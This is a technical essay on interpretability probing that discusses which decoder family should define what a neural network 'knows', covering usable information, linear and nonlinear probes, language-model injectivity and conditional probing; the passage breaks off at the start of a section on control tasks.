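# Which decoder should define what a neural network knows

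## What a decoder family is and why claims about knowledge depend on it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers from earlier layers. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers the network computes there for a given input. A large language model computes a separate activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and each activation has thousands of coordinates. The coordinates have no labels, and inspecting them one at a time seldom helps explain what they represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons that respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

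To find out whether a model represents that a noun is plural, or that a sentence is false, a researcher has to apply a function, called a decoder, that takes the model's activations and predicts that property. Two decoders can make opposite predictions from the same activations, so a claim like "this model knows the sentence is false" always depends on a decoder family, the set of decoders that the person making the claim is willing to use. People disagree about what that set should contain.

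Every language model has one decoder built in. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. A linear map called the unembedding turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. But the unembedding only decodes what the model might write next. For most properties that interest researchers, no part of the network outputs the answer directly, so researchers have to build a decoder themselves.

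### How a probe works

Researchers usually build a decoder by training it on labelled examples while keeping the network's weights frozen. The weights are the constants in the network's arithmetic, already set by its own training, and freezing them prevents the measurement from changing the network. A decoder trained this way is called a probe.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear probes to successive layers of image classifiers. Each probe computed softmax(Wh + b), where h is the layer's activation and training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many different locations. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes misclassified 99% of validation images at the input, 57% after the twelfth block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth and last block.

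The procedure has barely changed since. In Belinkov's notation in *Probing Classifiers*, a network f maps an input x to an output, f_l(x) is the activation at layer l, and a probe g maps f_l(x) to some property z. A researcher collects inputs with known values of z (words with their parts of speech, say), runs each one through f, stores the activations, fits g on most of the pairs and scores it on the rest. Scoring on held-out pairs is necessary because a probe with enough parameters can memorise its training examples whatever their labels. Alain and Bengio pointed out that very large networks can fit random labels on ImageNet, and that a probe which did the same would measure nothing. Researchers now check for this with control tasks, whose labels are deliberately arbitrary.

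Probes are commonly scored by accuracy or by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the probe's cutoff between "yes" and "no" and on how common each label is. If 90% of the test sentences are true, a probe that labels every sentence "true" has 90% accuracy. AUC needs no cutoff. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A probe that ranks every true sentence above every false one has an AUC of 1, but its accuracy can be 50% if its cutoff is in the wrong place.

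Either number is easier to compute than to interpret. Belinkov notes that people have taken good scores to mean that the representation is of high quality, or that the information in it is readable or extractable. They have taken bad scores to mean that the property is absent, or that it is present in some unusable form. These are different claims, and many papers made them without defining their terms.

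Simple features of the input text can also be enough to predict what a probe is looking for. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) rechecked published probes against a floor, the score that such features reach on their own. One set of probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only short word sequences from the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. Because the conversations were role-play written to reveal those attributes, Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them.

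### Usable information

Accuracy also ignores how confident the decoder was, while log loss takes it into account. If a decoder gives probability p to the correct label, its log loss on that example is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and 1 bit when p is 0.5. With two possible labels, a decoder that gives 0.9 to the correct label has a loss of 0.15 bits, and one that gives 0.9 to the wrong label has a loss of 3.3 bits.

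Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure of information on this quantity. Let X be the activation, Y the property and V the decoder family. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that decoder f gives to label y when it receives x. The "inf" (infimum) covers cases where members of V come as close as one likes to some value without quite reaching it. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for decoders that receive no input and have to guess blind. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

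I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

It measures how much the activation improves the best prediction that the family can make.

Xu and colleagues require V to satisfy one condition, which they call optional ignorance. If a decoder in V can output some distribution over the labels, V must also contain a decoder that outputs that distribution for every input and when given no input. V therefore always includes decoders that ignore the activation. Linear probes meet this condition because setting W to zero leaves only b.

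Usable information is therefore never negative. A decoder that receives X can still output the best prediction available without it, so H_V(Y|X) is never above H_V(Y). If X is independent of Y, the usable information is zero for every family.

A larger family never has a higher V-entropy. If U contains every decoder in V and some others, the lowest loss over U is at most the lowest loss over V. But a larger family can extract less usable information, because usable information is the loss without the activation minus the loss with it, and the first can fall by more than the second. For example, if Y is a fair coin flip, the activation X equals Y, and the decoders can output only 90/10 or 10/90, the lowest average loss is 1.74 bits without X and 0.15 with it. The usable information is then 1.58 bits, which is more than the 1 bit a fair coin flip contains. Adding a decoder that always outputs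 50/50 lowers the loss without X to 1 bit and the usable information to 0.85. Ordinary classification probes avoid this problem because their constant term b lets them match the overall frequencies of the labels. H_V(Y) is therefore the same for all of them, and among such families a larger one extracts at least as much usable information.

Two familiar statistics are special cases of usable information. If V contains every function from activations to label distributions, the best decoder outputs the true conditional probabilities, and usable information equals Shannon mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For a numerical property, V can instead contain predictors that output a bell curve of fixed width, centred on a linear function of X. With the width that Xu and colleagues choose, log loss (now in natural-log units) is the squared error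 plus a constant. The constants cancel in the subtraction, leaving the variance of Y minus the mean squared error of the best linear regression. This equals R² times the variance of Y, where R² is the share of variance that the regression explains.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) made explicit in *Conditional probing* that people who trained probes had already been estimating usable information. The functional form of the probe fixes V, training searches for the infimum, and the average log loss on held-out data estimates H_V(Y|X). Using softmax-linear probes, they found that the first contextual layer of ELMo, an older language model, gave 0.99 bits more about a word's grammatical relation than the model's context-free word vectors, and the second layer gave 0.81 bits more.

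A badly trained probe is still a member of V, so apart from sampling noise it can only underestimate the usable information. This risk is slight for linear probes, because fitting them is a convex problem with no poor local optima. Flexible families also risk overfitting, and the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove gets looser as the family gets more complex.

None of this determines which V to use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property. They think researchers should choose V for reasons outside the theory, and they decline to name a correct family.

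### Two bits and their product

A small example shows how much claims about knowledge depend on the choice of decoder family. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips, each −1 or +1, and let the label y be their product, so that y is +1 when the flips agree and −1 when they differ. The activation at some layer is the pair (x₁, x₂). The last two columns of the table show a later layer. ReLU is a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

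| x₁ | x₂ | y = x₁x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |

Blind, the best guess is even odds, at a loss of 1 bit. That fixes H_V(Y) at 1 for every family below.

A linear probe computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and turns it into a probability with the logistic function. Its log loss on an example depends only on the margin y·s, which is positive when the probe gives the correct label a probability above one half. From the top row down, the four margins are w₁ + w₂ + b, −w₁ + w₂ − b, w₁ − w₂ − b and −w₁ − w₂ + b. They add up to zero whatever the weights are, so raising the margin on one row lowers it on at least one other. Log loss is convex in the margin, so a negative margin raises the loss more than an equal positive margin lowers it. The average loss is therefore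 lowest when all four margins are zero and the probe outputs one half on every row. H_V(Y|X) is then 1 bit, and the linear family extracts 0 bits.

The other metrics do not all give the same result. On these four cases, a linear score has an AUC of 0.5 for any choice of weights, but with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1 it classifies three of the four correctly and gets the fourth wrong with high confidence. Someone who reported only the 75% accuracy might mistake it for partial knowledge of the product.

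Adding a term w₃x₁x₂ to the score extends the decoder family to include the product. With the other weights at zero, the margin is w₃ on every row. The loss is about 0.01 bits at w₃ = 5 and goes to zero as w₃ grows, so this family extracts the full 1 bit from the same activations.

Now suppose the network has another layer, with the two units in the table. The product equals the sum of these units minus one, so a linear probe on this layer needs only a weighted sum to recover it. The probe extracts 1 bit, whereas the linear probe on the previous layer extracted none.

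Shannon information stays at 1 bit because the activation determines the label both before and after the extra layer. The extra layer raises usable information for the linear family from 0 to 1 bit, an increase that the data processing inequality rules out for Shannon information. The example is well known in information theory, and in the terms of *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012), the two bits specify the label synergistically, because together they carry 1 bit about it and each alone carries 0. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states the general point that a representation can have high total information about a property but low usable information for linear predictors if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form.

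The two ReLU units could instead be part of the decoder. A probe that uses them as its hidden layer and takes (x₁, x₂) as input does the same arithmetic as the network's extra layer followed by a linear probe. The only difference is whether the researcher or the network supplies the hidden layer.

Real networks can have this structure. Othello-GPT is a transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Whether a disc is black depends jointly on whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black, which is the two-bit product again. Garg reports that a linear probe for "black, white or empty" has an accuracy of 0.74, below the 0.80 achievable from knowing only who placed each disc. A nonlinear probe with the same labels closes 45% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. With the labels "mine, theirs or empty", a linear probe reaches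 0.99.

### Too generous and too strict

Suppose two networks both have the pair of bits (x₁, x₂) as their first-layer activation. Network A passes the bits along and never combines them, while network B multiplies them in its next layer and bases its output on the product. If the decoder family contains the product, both networks have 1 bit of information about it at the first layer. That is too generous for A, because the decoder did the multiplication. Under the linear family, both networks have 0 bits, which is too strict for B because its own next layer computes the product from those activations.

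The first-layer activations of A and B are identical, so no probe on that layer can be right about both, whichever decoder family it comes from. Distinguishing A from B requires evidence about what the rest of the network does.

Barez and colleagues describe the generous error as confusing a property that is *computable from* an activation with one that is *encoded in* it. They also warn against the strict error, and count inferring "not encoded" from a low probe score among the inappropriate uses of probing. An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how that inference can go wrong. On three datasets from fairness research, they trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover it with other families. The attribute was well hidden from the family used in training but not from different ones, so an auditor who had only the first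 family would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

"Knows" can mean holding information or using it, and people in this debate use the word in both senses. Suppose network C computes the product in some layer but does not use it to produce its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) separates available information, the Shannon information that the hidden state carries about the correct answer, from used information, which is what the model's actual decision carries. Routing efficiency is used information divided by available information. C has 1 bit available and 0 bits used, so its routing efficiency is zero. Whether it is too generous to credit C with the product depends on which sense of "knows" is meant. Even with this distinction, we still have to choose a decoder, because network A also has 1 bit available in Shannon's sense, though it never multiplies, and because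 in practice the paper's method uses a probe to put a lower bound on available information.

### Five candidate families

The proposals for which decoders should count fall into five groups.

- Any decoder at all: V contains every function, so the network knows whatever its activations carry in Shannon's sense.
- Linear probes: V contains weighted sums of activation coordinates, usually with a logistic or softmax function on top.
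- Nonlinear probes: V also contains richer forms, such as polynomials or small multi-layer networks.
- The network's own later layers: the decoder is machinery that the network already has, as in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), where the model's own output head reads each layer and the score is how much better it predicts an answer when the model has seen the question.
- Readouts in plain language: a language model in the role of verbalizer takes the activation and describes in words what it contains, or answers questions about it.

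## Allowing any decoder, and how processing creates usable information

If V contains every function, we no longer have to choose a decoder. What the network knows about a property then depends only on its activations, and a probe is just a tool for measuring them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues make the best case for this view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They also accept that the view leaves very little to learn from probing.

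### The case for the best available probe

Their target is the Shannon mutual information between a representation R and a linguistic property T, such as a word's part of speech:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T|R) is the uncertainty about T that remains for someone who has R and makes perfect use of it. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would take the true probability of every label given every activation. But a probe q that outputs probabilities has an average log loss H_q(T|R), and this loss splits into two parts:

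H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So H(T) − H_q(T|R) is at most the mutual information, and the gap between them is exactly this divergence. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, and restricting the probe to linear functions can never tighten it.

On this account, a probe is no better for being simple. Hewitt and Liang asked in 2019 whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or whether the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because learning to predict T from R means finding out what information R contains about T. A probe could not learn to predict new examples of T from vectors unrelated to it. They also see no reason to penalise probes that memorise, since memory is part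 of linguistic competence too, most obviously in learning words.

The view is strongest when the question is whether information is absent. If the mutual information is zero, no decoder can beat guessing. A failed linear probe doesn't show that every decoder would fail, and neither did the failed neural networks in the fairness experiment by Xu and colleagues. Someone who has to guarantee that stored activations do not reveal a user's identity needs a claim about all decoders. However, probes only give lower bounds on mutual information, so no probing result can establish that it is zero.

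### Why every layer gets the same score

The data processing inequality states that for any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Anyone who has X can compute t(X), so whatever they could predict from t(X) they can also predict from X. A network's activations are a function of its input sentence, so they cannot contain more information about syntax than the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues then assume that BERT, the language model they study, never gives two different sentences the same activations. If so, BERT has an inverse, and they can apply the inequality twice:

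I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

The first and last terms are equal, so the middle term equals them too. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and we know this without training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations.

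They defended the assumption informally: there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so a coincidence is vanishingly unlikely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove the corresponding result for transformers that predict each token from the ones before it. (The field calls these "decoder-only" models, in an unrelated sense of "decoder".) For two different prompts s and s′, they consider

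h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

where θ is the network's weights and r is the final activation at the last token. The prompts collide when h is zero. Attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions are all real-analytic in the weights, meaning that near every point they equal their own Taylor series, and therefore so is h. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for example by making an attention head look at the first position where the prompts differ. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore cause a collision with probability zero. Gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with positive volume into a set with none, so the result survives any finite number of training steps.

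Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding vector. The theorem also does not cover non-smooth functions such as ReLU or weights rounded to a few bits. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no collisions. They also found none in the models they tested with rounded weights.

They also recovered prompts from activations, using an algorithm called SIPIT that takes the activations at every position in one layer. It runs candidate first tokens through the network until one reproduces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. When a probe fails, they write, "it is not because the information is missing". They argue that a company that stores activations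 is storing its users' text, and should have the same data-protection duties as it would for the text itself. Allowing any decoder is the right standard for privacy, because an eavesdropper can use whatever decoder works.

Even so, SIPIT needs a copy of the network and the activations at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from just the final activation to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical criterion, counting a model as invertible if someone can actually find a function that inverts it.

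The theorem does not work as an account of knowledge, because it also holds at initialisation, before the network has learned anything. If the prompt settles a property, such as whether a number in it is prime, the final activation carries all the Shannon information about that property both before and after training. If carrying this information were enough for knowledge, training would add no knowledge of the property.

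A powerful enough decoder might identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not mean that the retina recognises objects. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", and *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) applies the idea to machine learning. When each layer depends only on the one before, anything that an unrestricted decoder can find in a late layer it can also find in an early one, so it cannot show where the network computes anything. Ivanova and colleagues still recommend unrestricted decoders for the narrow question of whether activity predicts a property at all, as when researchers try to predict a clinical disorder from brain recordings.

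In practice, nobody has an unrestricted decoder. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks with varying numbers of layers and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. By their own argument, BERT cannot have less information about parts of speech than fastText, since its activations determine which word they belong to. But in six languages, they estimated less information for BERT. In Turkish, the probe's remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues blame the finite training data, and they concede that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, which mutual information does not measure. They ask the field to define this ease rigorously and name the theory of usable information as a possible attempt.

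### When processing makes information usable

Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with an encrypted message. Let X be the encrypted text, t the decryption algorithm and Y a label such as the message's topic. With unlimited computation, each version of the text determines the other, so they have the same mutual information with the topic. Now let V be a class of language-processing models. These models can predict the topic from the plain text but get almost nothing from the encrypted text:

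I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0

Alain and Bengio make the same point by comparing a photograph of a lion with the file's raw bytes printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to react.

Processing cannot always help, and the condition under which it cannot is easy to derive. Suppose that for every decoder f in V, the decoder that first applies t and then f is also in V. The family is then closed under t. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest loss over all of V, including these two-step decoders, so it is at most the lowest loss that the two-step decoders achieve:

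H_V(Y|X) ≤ inf over f in V of E[ −log f[t(X)](y) ] = H_V(Y|t(X))

H_V(Y) does not involve X or t(X). Subtracting both sides from it gives

I_V(t(X)→Y) ≤ I_V(X→Y)

The data processing inequality holds for usable information whenever the decoder family is closed under the processing, meaning that the processing followed by any decoder in the family is also a decoder in the family. Processing can therefore add usable information only if it performs a step that the decoders cannot. In the encryption example, decryption adds usable information because the language models cannot decrypt. If the family contains all functions, no processing can add usable information.

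The inequality also holds for losses other than log loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves it for any loss with a finite set of possible actions, as long as the decision rules are unrestricted. Switching from log loss to accuracy would therefore not produce a gain, but restricting the decoder can.

For linear probes the condition is easy to check. Suppose a layer computes t(x) = Ax + c, and a probe on its output computes Wt(x) + b. Substituting gives

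W(Ax + c) + b = (WA)x + (Wc + b)

which is a linear probe on x. A linear layer therefore never increases what linear probes can extract. If A is invertible, the same argument run backwards shows that it never decreases it either.

A ReLU layer is different. A linear probe on its output computes W·ReLU(Ax + c) + b, which generally has a kink wherever a coordinate of Ax + c crosses zero, while a weighted sum of the coordinates of x has no kinks. This is how the layer in the two-bit example raised the usable information about the product from 0 to 1 bit. Going outside the decoder's original family makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee it. The same layer maps both (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) to (0, 0), so a linear probe can no longer recover x₁ in those two cases, and the usable information about x₁ alone falls from 1 bit to half a bit.

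Even an untrained layer can make information more usable. Alain and Bengio used linear probes to predict handwritten digits from the layers of a small image classifier with random weights. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

Processing can also put information out of a decoder's reach. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on computing time. An algorithm counts as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One example is a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic function that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. The output has at most k bits of Shannon entropy, but Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to efficient computation, its entropy exceeds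 the seed's by nearly n − k bits. They also note that such an increase is bounded if the function has a short inverse that runs efficiently. Similarly, in the closure argument, a decoder that can undo t loses nothing when t is applied.

They also trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple deterministic rule. The starting state determines the final state, so the Shannon uncertainty is zero under every rule. But the models quickly learned to predict rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54.

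The closure condition makes it hard to use a broad family of decoders to see what each layer contributes. If V contains every efficient function, it is closed under the layers of any ordinary network, so no layer can add usable information. We can measure a layer's contribution only if the family excludes something the layer computes.

### Does this violate the data processing inequality?

Papers on usable information disagree about how to describe the gain. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information "in violation of the data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024), which uses the measure to look for flaws in datasets, says there is no violation, because extracting a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), a study of how product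 listings influence AI agents, returns to the encryption example and calls it a violation. Kawin Ethayarajh co-wrote both later papers.

The disagreement is mostly about terminology. The inequality is a theorem about Shannon mutual information, and decryption is not a counterexample because it leaves mutual information unchanged. The analogous statement about usable information holds only for some decoder families.

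The wording can still mislead people about what a network knows. Saying that processing only exposes existing information suggests that the first layer already had everything, which is the retina problem again. We can instead say that the layer that did the processing created the information, but this is true only relative to a decoder that could not have done that processing itself.

### A system knows what it makes easier to predict

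Hewitt and colleagues take Pimentel's result to show that the purpose of probing was never to estimate mutual information. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, an essay about the same work, Hewitt instead proposes that a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict.

Hewitt starts from a puzzle in Aaronson (2011), *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. In 2011 the largest known prime was p = 2^43112609 − 1. Let p′ be the first prime larger than p. It exists, its description picks out exactly one number, and a computer would eventually find it, so the puzzle is why p′ isn't the largest known prime instead. Aaronson answers that we have an algorithm that writes out the digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but he knew of no similarly efficient algorithm that provably finds the next prime. Hewitt concludes that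 how much knowledge a description gives us depends on how much work is left to do. He adds that the next even number after p doesn't raise this problem.

He then imagines three boxes that take 3SAT problems as input. A 3SAT problem is a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that make the formula true. There are 2^n combinations of values, and no one knows an efficient method.

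- The gold box outputs values that make the formula true whenever such values exist.
- The unk box does the same but writes "blep" and "fren" in place of 1 and 0. A coin flip when the box was built determined which word means which.
- The id box outputs a different whole number for each formula, like a serial number.

Hewitt credits the gold box with knowledge of 3SAT. He also credits the unk box, because a very simple decoder can recover the solution from its output. Someone who has the formula could try both translations and check which works. He credits the id box with no knowledge, because a decoder would still have to solve the formula. But the serial number it outputs identifies the formula, so an unrestricted decoder could recover the solution from it.

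Using injectivity as evidence of knowledge has the same problem. Injectivity means that a language model gives every prompt its own activation, and the id box does the same for formulas. Hewitt thinks trained networks are often more like the unk box, in that they have done much of the computation and stored the result in an unfamiliar code, which a probe translates.

### Baselined and conditional probing

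To measure whether a system makes a property easier to predict, one has to specify easier than what. Let B be a baseline, such as the network's input or a word vector that ignores context, and let Perf_V be the performance of the best probe in V. Baselined probing computes

Perf_V(R) − Perf_V(B)

If performance is negative log loss, this estimates I_V(R→Y) − I_V(B→Y). When the decoders are unrestricted, the baseline is the input and the network is injective, the true difference is always zero. Hewitt's criterion therefore only works with a restricted family of decoders.

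Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide what a representation adds. Hewitt gives the example of a sentence that contains "record" both as a noun and as a verb. A probe on context-free word vectors gives both occurrences the same tag and gets 75% of the words right. A second representation encodes the part of speech only when it is not the word's most common one, and is a vector of zeros otherwise. A probe on this representation gets 25% right. Subtracting the baseline's 75% leaves −50 percentage points, even though the representation contains exactly what the word vectors lack.

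Conditional probing gives the probe both:

Perf_V([R;B]) − Perf_V(B)

Here [R;B] is the two vectors joined end to end. In the example, the joint probe gets every word right and the conditional score is +25 points. With log loss, this estimates conditional usable information:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

The family still matters because it limits how the probe can combine its inputs. If B and R are the two bits from the earlier example and Y is their product, adding R to B provides 1 bit of information about Y in Shannon's sense but none for a linear probe.

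Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit an earlier observation that ELMo's first contextual layer seemed to have more information about parts of speech than its second. On a coarse set of 17 tags, the two layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits with baselined probing, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits with conditional probing. About half of the apparent decline therefore came from the second layer losing information that the word vectors already provided. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, part-of-speech information missing from the input layer also lasted into much deeper layers than baselined probing had suggested.

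The choice of baseline can affect whether a network counts as knowing something as much as the choice of decoder can. Digits are easier to predict from the activations of Alain and Bengio's random network than from raw pixels, so by Hewitt's criterion the network knows something about digits. Someone who finds this absurd could use the untrained network's activations as the baseline B and credit the trained network only with what it adds. Hewitt's definition allows other baselines but does not determine which one to use.

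### Two objections to Hewitt's account

A network might make a property easy to predict but never use it. Hewitt replies that this does not matter for his purposes, because people adapt the same network to many tasks, fine-tune it, or feed its middle layers into other systems. What is easy to extract is therefore worth knowing even if the original network does not use it. He accepts that a book also has knowledge in this sense.

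This is a good answer for someone choosing a network to build on. It does not help someone who wants to know why a deployed model made a particular decision, because a property that the model ignores cannot have influenced that decision. Ivanova and colleagues, including Hewitt, treat whether a model uses a property as a separate question that calls for interventions. They suggest that a decodable property is not always relevant to the task, citing an experiment in which probes could decode a property that researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs.

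The other objection is that, on this account, a network would know more as soon as someone invented a better way to extract a property from it. Hewitt offers two replies. One is to accept that a network's knowledge depends on who is trying to access it. The other is that the better method was possible all along, so our current methods only give a lower bound on what the network knows.

The lower-bound reply works for a probe's performance on R, but not for the difference between R and a baseline, which is what "easier to predict" refers to, because a better method may work on the baseline too. If someone found a fast algorithm for 3SAT, solving the formulas directly would become easy, and the gold box would lose most of its advantage without any change to the box. If the bound is supposed to cover every efficient method anyone could ever discover, V becomes so large that the closure condition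 applies, and the network gets no credit for anything it computes efficiently from its input.

A further complication is that Aaronson's criterion for a known prime depends on what people can prove. Cramér's conjecture implies that the gaps between primes are small enough for a simple search to find p′ efficiently, and Aaronson notes that a proof of the conjecture would make p′ a known prime by his criterion. The proof would change only our assurance that the search is fast, and the algorithm would stay the same. Hewitt's second reply can still account for this case, since the method existed before the proof.

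Accepting that knowledge is relative to a decoder seems the safer reply. With the decoder family V and the baseline B fixed, the difference in usable information is a definite quantity, and better training only improves the estimate of it. But "the network knows Y" is then an incomplete claim unless V and B are specified.

### Requiring a representation to discard its input

Another remedy allows powerful decoders but adds a second test. In *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks*, Kalburge and colleagues (2025) require that a representation make the relevant property decodable and also discard irrelevant detail about the input. The retina fails the second test as a representation of objects because it keeps far too much of the image. The id box fails too, because its serial number still identifies the whole formula.

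Kalburge and colleagues trained small networks to estimate a hidden quantity from 100 noisy input neurons. In one task both halves of the input depended on the same stimulus, and in the other the network had to add two different stimuli. The best possible answer uses a posterior, the probability of each value of the stimulus given the noisy input. Earlier work had suggested that networks trained only to give accurate answers come to represent posteriors, and a nonlinear probe could indeed decode them from the hidden layer. But another decoder could reconstruct the inputs from the same layer. Most of the trained networks resembled a control network that simply copied its inputs there, so relying on the first probe alone would have overstated what they had learned to represent.

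A language model's final activation almost surely determines the entire prompt, so it discards nothing in Shannon's sense, and under a strict version of the test, language models would not represent anything. Yet keeping details of the prompt is useful, since the model may have to quote them later, and it does not prevent the model from computing other things. The test is more reasonable if "discarded" means that some limited decoder can no longer recover the detail. Kalburge and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers of 300 units to reconstruct the inputs, so their test also depends on a choice of decoder.

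## The case for linear probes

If the decoder family must be restricted, the simplest proposal is to allow only weighted sums. A linear probe cannot multiply two bits or decrypt a message, so when it recovers a property that depends on such steps, something before the probe must have carried them out. Supporters also argue that the choice is not arbitrary, because networks read their own activations through weighted sums.

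### Why networks might store information linearly

An image classifier ends with a linear map and a softmax, the same form as a linear probe. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the layer before them towards activations that weighted sums can separate into classes. Alain and Bengio point out that training directly encourages this only in the last layer, and that any linear separability further back "happens only as a by-product". They were surprised by how regularly separability increased with depth, since the training objective does not require it.

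In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens. Training pushes the last layer to make the next token linearly readable, but that doesn't mean truth or grammar will be linearly readable too. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) cite the lack of this pressure on earlier layers as an argument for nonlinear probes.

Linear methods often work best in the middle of the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six properties, including truthfulness and sycophancy, in which linear probes did best at the fifteenth of 28 layers. The theorems that derive linear structure from softmax and cross-entropy training cover only the last layer, so they cannot fully explain these results. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

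Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a reason that would apply at every layer. They popularised the linear representation hypothesis, on which a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space:

activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Here z_i is how strongly feature i is present and a_i is its direction. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, so a neuron in the next layer can respond to a feature stored as a direction in a single step. Reading a feature stored nonlinearly would take more layers. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks can build nonlinear representations but expect these to be inefficient.

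Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, go further and argue that the transformer's architecture forces linear structure. They assume a standard transformer in which each layer adds to a running total, attention heads read that total through linear maps, the unembedding is linear, and the same weights apply at every position in the text.

A feature f is called "communicable" if at least two contexts share a value of it and a linear readout recovers it. Formally, if h(c) is the activation in context c and W is one of the network's linear maps, there must be a vector φ and a function g such that φᵀWh(c) = g(f(c)) in every context. By the theorem, every communicable feature f has one subspace, the same in all contexts, that contains the part of the activation relevant to f. If w = Wᵀφ, the readout is wᵀh(c), so the activations of two contexts with the same readout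 can differ only in directions orthogonal to w.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests, because the definition of "communicable" already requires a linear decoder, w, that recovers g(f). The theorem does not show that a network must store any particular property in a linearly decodable form. In the two-bit example, the next layer reads the bits through a linear map, but their product is not linearly decodable from the first layer, so the theorem does not apply to the product. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features that work through nonlinear gating may lack the structure the paper describes.

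Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual unembedding. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. The gap could not have occurred with an ordinary unembedding, which would have been a linear decoder with the transformer's accuracy. The form of the readout therefore constrains how the layer it reads represents the model's answer, but not how that layer represents other information.

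### Control tasks and selectivity

The other main argument for linear probes is that they are too weak to do the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to test this. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows:

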